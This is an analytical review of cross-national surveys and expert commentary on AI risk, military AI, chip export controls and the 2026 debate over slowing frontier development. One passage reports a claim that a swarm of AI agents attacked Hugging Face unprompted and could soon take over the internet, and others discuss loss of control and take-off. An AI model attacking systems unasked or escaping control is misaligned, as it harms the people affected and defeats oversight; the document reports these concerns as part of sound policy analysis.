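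The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she coded most of the replies by hand, and that more people mentioned the control or alignment of future AI than mentioned existential risk. The figure rises to 12% if existential risk is combined with the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. This is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories, and some of these worries have little to do with extinction. Still, a fairer summary is that somewhere between 3% and 12% of researchers worried most about losing control of AI in some form.

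Only about seven people (0.2%) named geopolitics, meaning competition or conflict between states, as their main worry. This fits the low rating for US–China competition in 2019, although the question allowed only one main worry, so it didn't measure how seriously people took the others. Some respondents mentioned armed forces among those who might misuse AI, and the team could have counted those answers as malicious use.

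UCL's survey could say far more about national differences than it has so far. Of the 3,765 respondents who named their country of work, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China, while 29% of respondents lived in EU countries. That puts roughly 300 people in China and 940 in the United States. If half of each group agreed with some statement, the standard error of the gap between them would be

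√(0.25/300 + 0.25/940) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points, so a single comparison could detect a gap of about seven points.

O'Donovan and colleagues report only one comparison by country. They compared researchers based in the United Kingdom with the rest, to set the results beside surveys of the British public, and found no substantial differences on any major issue. UK researchers were unlikely to differ sharply from a sample drawn largely from the United States and Europe, so this result provides little evidence about researchers in China or India. The questionnaire was available only in English, and the team took its list of authors from English-language papers, so Chinese researchers who publish mainly in Chinese had little chance of being invited.

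The team's full report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists among its main findings that researchers do not share a single view. The differences O'Donovan and colleagues have published are by gender, sector and belief about the future. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%). People who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than people who didn't (5% against 1%). Any future breakdown by country would need to allow for these differences, because the mix of men and women, or of university and company researchers, may vary between countries.

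### What has changed since 2019

Zhang and colleagues warned that their results described one moment, and the relationship between AI research and armed forces has changed a good deal since. In *The implicated scientist*, a workshop paper that urges researchers to refuse military collaborations, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) describe technology companies announcing defence work that they would once have kept quiet. Google, which dropped Project Maven after the protests of 2018, has since announced a generative AI collaboration with the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Microsoft and Meta have also signed agreements with defence companies.

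Governments are also committing more money to defence. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of AI-related spending by the US Department of Defense rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Most NATO members have agreed to raise military spending to 5% of national income by 2035, and Canada plans to increase defence-related research and development by 85%. More academics will therefore probably depend on military grants, which could make them more tolerant of military work or less willing to criticise it in a survey.

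Europe may have changed the most. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought a large war to the continent, and autonomous drones have become an important part of it. *“The choice is none”: AI and the militarization of European research* quotes a March 2025 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, called for investment to close capability gaps with Russia, the United States and China, with military AI as a prime example. A researcher in Warsaw or Helsinki who strongly opposed all weapons work in 2019 may now see work on defensive drones differently. Any such shift in opinion has probably been larger in countries close to Russia, so the single category "Europe" could hide a gap between European countries.

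Some opposition to military work remains. Google and Amazon employees have campaigned against their companies' cloud contracts with the Israeli government and military, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say a similar campaign helped make Microsoft reduce its ties to the Israeli military. In the UCL survey, researchers were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education. This suggests reluctance was still common in mid-2024, but the question covered funding for all military uses, so the answers can't be compared directly with the 58% who strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons in 2019.

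The technology has also changed since these surveys. The 2019 governance survey ran three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the UCL survey closed before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as Tech Brew points out. More capable systems could make researchers more worried about AI in weapons, or convince some of them that their own country needs it. The mix of these reactions might well differ by country, in which case the national gaps of 2019 would be a poor guide to today's.

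## Surveys within single countries

Most of the China-educated researchers in the 2019 governance survey had left China. Single-country surveys reach the people who stayed, usually in their own language. But each team writes its own questions, so Chinese and American percentages seldom measure the same thing.

To be comparable, two separate surveys should ask the same question with the same answer options, sample similar groups, and take place at about the same time. Engineers in one country, for example, should not be compared with the general public in another. Timing matters because opinion about AI changes quickly, as the shift in predicted dates for HLMI between 2022 and 2023 showed.

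### A Chinese survey on "strong AI"

The Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, ran a survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Zeng and Sun (2023) report 1,032 valid responses in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. The team posted the 13-question survey online and shared it on the messaging app WeChat. About 29% of respondents, roughly 300 people, worked in AI, half as scholars and half in technology development. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other occupations. The group closest to an expert panel was 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies.

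"Strong AI" in this questionnaire covered both AI that can do everything humans can and superintelligence, which surpasses them. Among all respondents, 68% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, but 77% thought people should develop it. In the honoured group, the figures were 72% and 79%. About 60 people in that group answered, so the standard error of the 72% is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 61) ≈ 0.057, or nearly six percentage points. These differences are too small to show that the group's views differ from those of other respondents.

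Someone could honestly answer yes whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, so the 68% doesn't measure how large respondents thought the risk was. Comparing it with the 5% median from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI therefore can't show that Chinese respondents are far more afraid.

Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere. This would be surprising, since Asian-educated researchers gave earlier dates in the Expert Survey, but the numbers don't support the claim. About 89% of respondents picked one of the dates on offer, but the last option was the open-ended "after 2120", so the 89% is just the share who expect strong AI at some point. Zeng and Sun compare it with a 90% figure for the year 2109 from a 2018 paper by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, as if the 89% were also tied to a date. The most popular single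 answer in the Chinese survey was 2050, which doesn't look especially late.

In the same report, Zeng and Sun mention a 2016 poll that allows a better comparison. Of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society based in the United States, 75% thought superintelligence was achievable. In the honoured Chinese group, 81% thought strong AI was achievable. The questions are similar and both groups consist of senior people whom their peers had honoured, though the polls were five years apart. The gap of about six points has a standard error of about seven, so there is no sign of a national difference.

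### Chinese reactions to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within days, Zeng and colleagues were collecting Chinese reactions through an anonymous online questionnaire, which 566 people had answered by 4 April. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) gives the results by occupation.

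Opinion on the pause split roughly into thirds. About 27% supported it and another 6% wanted to stop research on all large models for six months, while 31% were opposed and 30% thought a pause would have no effect. Among people who worked on large models, 46% were opposed, but 81% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did 93% of other AI researchers and 91% of the whole sample.

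The published percentages for people working on large models fit a group of 70 (32 opposed to the pause, 57 in favour of the framework). If so, the 46% opposed to the pause has a standard error of about six points. The answers still suggest that opposing a pause is different from dismissing the risks, at least among Chinese developers, which the pause question alone would not have shown.

No later survey devoted to AI researchers in China seems to have appeared in English. The UCL survey reached a probably larger group of specialists in China in 2024, but O'Donovan and colleagues have not published that group's answers separately.

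### Elite students and the American polls

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, did more than anyone else to make Chinese answers comparable with Western ones, taking much of their questionnaire from American polls, especially one that the research group Rethink Priorities published in May 2023. From 18 to 20 April 2024 they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, in Chinese, through online forums open only to students there. Each respondent received between 3 and 20 yuan. These students are not AI experts, though many will have influential jobs and some will work in AI laboratories.

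Corvino and Li conclude that the most advanced Chinese students worry less about an existential threat from AI than their counterparts in the United States and Europe. The table shows the students' answers alongside the American answers that Corvino and Li cite.

| Subject | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, 2023 | Match in wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects of AI on one's daily life | 49% not very worried | 72% worried little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) | Same question |
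| Causes of human extinction, ranked | AI last | AI last among similar options (Rethink Priorities) | Nearly the same |
| Six-month pause in AI development | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities) | Similar, but the American version described the letter |
| AI as a threat to humanity | 17% agree | 44% call extinction very or somewhat likely (YouGov) | Agreement against likelihood |
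| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50% agree | 67% call it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) | Agreement against likelihood |

On the question with identical wording, the students were more worried than American adults. Corvino and Li note that fewer of the students were unconcerned, but their conclusion doesn't reflect this. The answer options may have differed, since 20% of the students were neutral or uncertain. Even if all of those students were counted as unworried, the share of unworried students would be 69%, compared with 72% of American adults. Both groups put AI at the bottom when ranking extinction risks.

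The main evidence that the students feared extinction less comes from a question that was worded inconsistently. Corvino and Li print the question as asking how worried students were, but report the answers as agreement or disagreement and compare them with American estimates of likelihood. A person can think extinction "somewhat likely" on one scale and tick "neutral" on another. Wording also had a large effect among Americans. Rethink Priorities got lower figures than YouGov when it asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years.

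For every question, the Chinese respondents are students at two of the country's most selective universities, who differ from the average American adult in age and education as well as nationality. Students at universities such as Harvard and MIT would be a fairer comparison. The surveys were also about a year apart, which matters most for the question about a pause. Americans answered within weeks of the open letter, when it was in the news, while the students answered after the six months it asked for had passed.

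So the comparison fails two of the three conditions on every question and meets the first only on some. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version of *Survey* asked what supported the claim that the students were less concerned, and the reply cited other Chinese polls as well as the translated questions. Those other polls are the stronger evidence, at least on benefits. In a 2022 Ipsos poll conducted in many countries, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Similarly, 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm.

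Some of the Chinese students' answers cast some doubt on the view that China is relaxed about AI. Surveillance received the most first-choice votes (27%) when they ranked the dangers of AI, and existential risk came second. About 61% rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% accepted it, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. Both majority views match official policy, and students had to give a WeChat ID to be paid, so some may have answered cautiously. Support for regulation in American polls ranges from 55% to 82% depending on the wording, so it is hard to call the Chinese figure distinctive.

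The article's summary drops the first digits of two figures, giving support for regulation as 31% instead of 85.31% and the share who think cooperation is necessary as 7% instead of 60.7%. Corvino and Li also cite Zeng and Sun for the claim that around 90% of respondents expected strong AI only after 2120, but that figure includes everyone who chose an earlier date.

### American AI professionals and the Pentagon

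The best-known survey of this kind in the United States asked about military work. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed industry staff, whereas most respondents to the 2019 governance survey were academics. They used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of these people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, a rate of 4%. Respondents were selected by where they worked, and 19% of those who gave their citizenship were not US citizens.

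Of the professionals surveyed, 38% felt positive in general about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Aiken and colleagues summarise this as most professionals being "positive or neutral", but it is equally true that most were negative or neutral. People who had worked for an employer with defence contracts were more favourable, perhaps because they knew the work better or because those who disliked it had chosen other employers.

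In the most informative part, an experiment, each of 118 respondents read about one randomly chosen hypothetical contract and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 asked about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of the 19 asked about giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. These groups are small, but the 44-point gap is about three times its standard error of 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

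The experiment came closest to testing national loyalty when it varied whether the work was for the United States alone or for a project with its allies. This made no significant difference to people's willingness to do the work. When asked separately what would make them more willing, 40% of those who already felt positive about defence work cited a growing threat from foreign adversaries, compared with only 9% of those who felt negative. Appeals to rivalry with other states may therefore mostly persuade people who already feel positive about defence work.

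CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared these results with a second American survey and concluded that both had found most technology professionals comfortable with defence projects. In the 2020 data, that finding depends on which projects people were asked about. Across all the hypothetical contracts, 64% were willing, but Aiken and colleagues chose the contracts. Only 46 of the 118 people read about a battlefield project, and the overall figure would have been lower if more had.

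None of this measures American opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. A headset that helps a soldier aim leaves the decision to fire with the soldier, so the finding that 42% would work on the headsets is consistent with the strong opposition to autonomous weapons that researchers expressed in 2019.

### Military officers

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has surveyed military officers on AI several times. His *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with senior officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the experiment drew nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) that doesn't represent the American armed forces.

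Lushenko used a *conjoint* design. Every officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong opponent. Software randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Because the features varied independently, the average rating of all scenarios that share a feature shows how much that feature affected trust. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

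| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
| --- | --- |
| Humans share control with the machine | 0.68 |
| The machine is fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |

Officers trusted fully autonomous systems less than systems under shared control, and trusted them even less when they were used for strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and average trust fell below neutral only when deaths were at their highest level. In written comments, several officers insisted on human oversight. One said they would never fully trust AI, however good it became, but accepted that it was a big part of the future.

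Officers didn't trust the technology more when a rival also had it, although Lushenko had expected them to, based on the idea of an arms race. Trust was about the same whether the other adopter was China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia, and some officers were warier of a system that China also had, because China might have learned to counter it. Every scenario was about American forces using AI, so the experiment can't show whether officers would judge the same weapon more harshly if a rival used it.

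Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as how to respond in a crisis. The scenario reads more like a question about equipment in the field, and he concedes that others may want to repeat the experiment with tasks that are explicitly strategic. "Trust" here means an expectation that the technology will perform reliably. An officer could trust an autonomous weapon to work and still want a treaty against it, so the average of 0.59 doesn't show that officers favour such weapons more than the researchers of 2019 did.

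Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, and reports that their attitudes depended on largely the same factors as those of American officers. Britain and the United States are close allies that fight and train together, so this agreement is unsurprising and is weak evidence about Chinese or Russian officers. Lushenko notes that evidence on how culture affects military trust in AI is lacking.

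Two countries are also too few to show which of them is unusual. If Chinese and American experts answered a well-matched question differently, the next step would be to see which side experts in Europe, India, South Korea, Japan, Israel and Russia were closer to. The UCL survey already has responses from India and the United Kingdom. Of its 714 respondents who worked in low- and middle-income countries, 60% were in China or India. Subtracting the 300 or so in China leaves roughly 130 in India. About 410 more respondents worked in the United Kingdom.

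### Do experts follow their public?

Public polls show a large and fairly stable difference between countries in how people view AI. The 2019 World Risk Poll asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020), 9% of people in China expected mostly harm, against 47% in North America and 43% in Europe. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents but fewer than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The article cautions that enthusiasm and fear can look identical from outside in a country that lived through mass layoffs in the 1990s, because people who expect AI to transform the job market may embrace it for fear of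 being left behind.

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, gives figures for young adults ("Gen Z") from interviews in July and August 2025. In China, 13% of them called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 40% in the United States. The share also varied within Asia. It was 40% in India and 39% in Indonesia, but 12% in Japan.

The 2023 Expert Survey suggests that experts' views on AI need not match those of the public in their home country. The Chinese public is among the least worried about AI. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were, like the Chinese public, more hopeful about good outcomes, but they also gave a higher median estimate for extinction. This is the nearest available test of whether Chinese researchers share their public's views, but it is imperfect because the Asian group included people educated in India, where the public is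 as worried as in the United States.

Surveys that put the same question to specialists and to other people avoid this problem. In the 2021 Chinese survey, people outside AI were more likely than those in the field to believe that strong AI poses an existential risk. The UK shows a similar gap on a different question. In 2023, 28% of the British public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed worldwide in 2024. The UK-based researchers answered much like the rest. The researchers and the British public did agree on the three most common harms.

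Experts' greater optimism does not seem to extend to military work. Aiken and colleagues found that American AI professionals had less trust than the American public in their country's military to develop AI in the public interest. Zhang and colleagues had found the same among researchers a year earlier. Experts can therefore be more confident than the public in the technology but less confident in the armed forces that want to use it. If a survey found Chinese engineers less worried than the American public, most of that difference would be due to their profession.

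## What experts say and write about the AI race and compute

None of the surveys so far asked experts whether limits on chip exports make the world safer, and the 2019 governance survey covered US–China competition only by asking experts to rate its importance. The evidence on compute and the race comes mostly from interviews, essays, journal articles and reports of unofficial meetings.

Experts' statements and writings show the reasons they give and the range of views within a country, which a rating from 0 to 3 can't, but they don't show how common a view is. If one Chinese researcher writes about fearing extinction, we learn that a Chinese researcher can hold and publish that view. Ten more quotations wouldn't tell us whether 5% or 50% of Chinese researchers agree, because journalists and analysts choose whom to quote, often for having something striking to say.

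### Is there a race?

Leaders of American AI companies often describe a contest with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing and notes that companies such as OpenAI cite the race when they argue against particular regulations, for instance on copyrighted material.

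Specialists on China are more divided. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, asked whether the American laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma with China, where both sides would gain from holding back but neither dares to do so alone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the dilemma was real. But he doubted that superintelligence would give China a decisive and permanent advantage, and said nuclear security specialists find that idea hard to accept. He said China's leaders value AI mainly for its uses in many industries, while Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer.

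Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier because he thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI, and to using AI to build better AI, than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, name AGI as their goal. Sheehan was describing China's political leadership and Chorzempa its companies, so both could be right. They work for American institutions, so their answers are better evidence of disagreement among American specialists than of what Chinese experts think.

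Chinese experts who accept that there is a race tend to blame the United States or the companies. Xin Qiang, who studies America at Fudan University in Shanghai, says fear of a strong Chinese competitor is pushing safety aside in US policy. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, describes a race between companies. He wrote in September 2026 that if he stopped working, other companies' models would still advance and end his career anyway. Like the American executives, he thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

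Others think a full race has not started or that people exaggerate how close it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds less secrecy and weaker technology controls in AI than in the nuclear arms race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the UK research centre GovAI, examines six common reasons for thinking China is catching up and finds most of them weak. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips.

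Experts disagree partly because they use different measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. Qian prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and by that measure she thinks China is nowhere close to catching up.

### Chip export controls

Amodei has made the best-known case for strict controls. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes his July 2026 version. He argues that more compute produces better models and that China can make few advanced chips itself, so it can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips. He adds that Chinese companies partly get round the shortage by *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which can bring them within a few months of the best American models.

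Anthropic has taken this position for some time. In early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made controls more important. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor the United States could control. A 2026 Anthropic policy paper cites an estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, that Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These statements all come from one company, so they should count as one view.

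Americans disagree about chip export controls. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), an opinion column rather than an expert analysis, argues that controls pushed China to spend heavily on its own chips and so reduced American leverage. The Huawei estimate suggests that this spending won't close the gap by 2027, although Huawei's output could grow even as its share falls, if Nvidia grows faster. The estimate can't show what will happen over ten or fifteen years. US policy in July 2026 was a compromise that allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% surcharge, but blocked the newer Blackwell chips.

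Bresnick, who studies the Chinese military at Georgetown's CSET, judges in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that controls have held back China's AI ambitions "to some degree".

The state newspaper *China Daily* cites the good performance and low cost of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi K3, as evidence that chip controls have failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Amodei treats DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten controls. The models' success alone doesn't show who is right, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips.

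Even if controls slow China down, they could raise the overall risk. A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which measures one country regards as defensive look aggressive to another and set off an arms race. People who agree completely about chips could therefore disagree about policy. Someone who mainly fears Chinese military superiority will tend to favour controls, while someone who mainly fears an accident that only joint rules could prevent has a reason to oppose them.

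### The exchange of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI was starting to accelerate its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

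Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, and should keep that lead as large as possible. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

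Within two days of Amodei's essay, China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering. Several Chinese specialists also commented. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) and *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected reactions for the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues spoke to two scholars for the *Financial Times*. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translated parts of the blog post Liu wrote the day after the essay appeared.

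| Person | Field or employer | Where the comment appeared | Main point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xin Qiang | American studies, Fudan University | *Global Times* | Containing China is displacing safety in US policy |
| Ma Jihua | Telecom and technology analyst | *Global Times*, twice | Companies want others to slow down while they keep going |
| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | *Global Times* | The call for a slowdown protects investors' interests |
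| Xiao Qian | AI governance, Tsinghua University | *Financial Times* | Chinese safety experts want to cooperate, but the essay leaves less room for it |
| Sun Chenghao | International security, Tsinghua University | *Financial Times* | Accusations of distillation get in the way of cooperation |
| Liu Shengyu | Researcher at DeepSeek | His own blog | Anthropic should not control the most advanced AI |

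The *Global Times* did not present any of the three people in its articles as an AI researcher. Ma appeared in both articles, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the second as *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), so one analyst's remarks supported three reports of what "Chinese experts" think. The three may well have meant what they said, but a party newspaper is very unlikely to have printed a scholar who sided with Amodei, so their agreement is very weak evidence of a consensus.

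Xiao's reply is more informative because she accepted that advanced AI is dangerous but objected to the essay's terms. Her institute had taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, and she said people in its field had hoped for more cooperation than the essay seemed to offer. Participants told Olcott and colleagues that both sides in those talks feared very powerful systems escaping control. The disagreement was therefore less about whether AI is dangerous than about whether safety measures should be combined with measures to preserve an American lead.

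Liu chose his own words and went further than anyone in the *Global Times*. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI for good to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The assumption that Chinese experts are hostile in state media but friendlier to American proposals in private does not hold for him. His blog was not private, though, and he broke off a remark about communism for fear that it would not get past the censors. Zhang reports that online comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, but the commenters were not a sample of Chinese researchers.

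Some of the Chinese criticism of Amodei resembled criticism made elsewhere. An unnamed expert in the *Global Times* called his motives mainly commercial. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that the French AI researcher Yann LeCun and Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks were already accusing Anthropic in January 2026 of stoking fear to influence regulation. *China Daily* also complained that a global safety framework without China is not global, which is a fair objection to Amodei's second step but ignores his third.

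### Whether a slowdown is possible

Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, as did Demis Hassabis, the British head of Google DeepMind, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk's full statement was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. The British commentator Elliot Leavy opposed it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), siding with Trump's view that whoever wins the AI race wins.

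In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, talks with China, and continued export controls.

His condition that the United States must stay ahead may never be met, however far behind China is, if the required lead has no fixed size. When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how large it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

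ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the assumption that China would keep going at the same speed if American companies slowed down. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't distill American models and copy proven American methods. If American companies held back new models for six months of extra safety tests, Chinese companies would also have to wait to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

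This weakens Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because the lead depends partly on what the leader releases. But the estimate assumes that Chinese companies can't easily replace what they now learn from American ones, and a long slowdown would give them more reason to try.

Ma thinks a slowdown won't happen because no company will really hold back. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts respond to the demand by arguing that if Americans are truly worried, the United States should first regulate AI at home, where it lacks even a basic federal framework.

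The unofficial talks produced more modest ideas, including shared safety tests and an official channel for warning the other country when an AI system behaves dangerously. One participant took a proposal to the Trump administration, but shortly before the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping there was no sign that it had gained support. By November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. Scott Singer, who also works on China at Carnegie, which took part in the talks, had predicted that growing dangers would force the two governments to talk. A hotline is far less than a slowdown, but it suggests that experts who disagree about the race can agree on narrow measures.

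### Studies of Chinese expert writing

Journalists usually want a quick reaction to the news, while Chinese-language journals publish longer arguments written mainly for colleagues in China. For *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) drew on many press reports, government plans and academic articles about military AI but did not count them. CSET later used defined sets of texts.

CSET's first set consisted of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 about AI and future weapons, written by officers in the People's Liberation Army, engineers in the defence industry and academics at leading Chinese universities. CSET chose people close to the work because official plans are a poor guide to what is happening. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, also from CSET, used 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by a similar range of writers. These later writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the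 United States militarily, but many feared that China's forces were still behind.

American and Chinese experts can thus each see their own country as the one under pressure. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick found that many Chinese defence writers also share a fear common in the West that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

These sets are better evidence than a handful of quotations because other analysts can check the same articles. But counting 59 articles is different from polling 59 experts, because one person can write several articles and people who publish on a subject usually care more about it than their colleagues do. Bresnick also set out to describe the obstacles facing China's military, so his study was bound to contain a lot of worry about them.

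Most studies of civilian AI focus on influential people and documents. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyse the second version of a safety framework from China's most influential AI standards body. They treat it as a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, and find growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. In an earlier Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report that China's new AI safety body gives prominence to experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophe.

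A framework of this kind records what experts and officials could agree to publish. It can show that loss of control has become an acceptable official concern, but individual experts may be much more or much less worried than the text suggests. Chinese experts also may not have reached these concerns independently. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers following the foreign debate closely and feeding it into policy, so some of the Chinese and American experts who give the same warning may have read the same essays.

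### Limited compute and a remote take-off

*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) offers one explanation for why existential risk gets less attention in China. American companies expect AI to start improving itself so quickly that people might lose control, often called take-off, and some think this is close. Chinese companies also work on self-improving AI, but they have less compute and progress more slowly, so they believe take-off is far away. Officials seem to agree, and worry more about political content, social stability and children's safety. In Chan's view, people who don't expect a crisis soon have little reason to accept a slowdown, especially while they are behind.

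An investor in two Chinese model developers told Olcott and colleagues that AI safety hardly ever came up at investor meetings. An executive said leading Chinese companies want to build AGI but generally assume Americans will build it first.

Other explanations fit the same remarks. The executive added that whoever builds AGI first will have to deal with the ethical questions, and Chorzempa similarly thinks Chinese companies expect to benefit from American work on safety. If so, they could be calm because they expect somebody else to solve the problem, even if take-off is near. A person familiar with Chinese regulators said that strict control isn't in China's interest while the country is catching up, which is a motive for playing down the danger, whatever the person believes about its timing.

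Some Chinese researchers warn of catastrophe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes them as an influential minority. It quotes a paper by Peking University scientists who say that if an intelligence explosion occurs, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". It also quotes Yi Zeng, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who says the main obstacle to coexistence between humans and AI lies with humans. Zeng also led the Chinese surveys of 2021 and 2023, so his remarks and those surveys are not entirely independent evidence of Chinese concern.

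These warnings don't refute Chan. The Peking University sentence is conditional, and someone can believe that take-off would be catastrophic and still think it is decades away. Chan is also writing mainly about political leaders and company founders, while the people quoted are academics. The warnings do rule out the cruder claim that Chinese experts in general are unconcerned about extinction, and the 68% of respondents in the 2021 survey who saw an existential risk also count against it.

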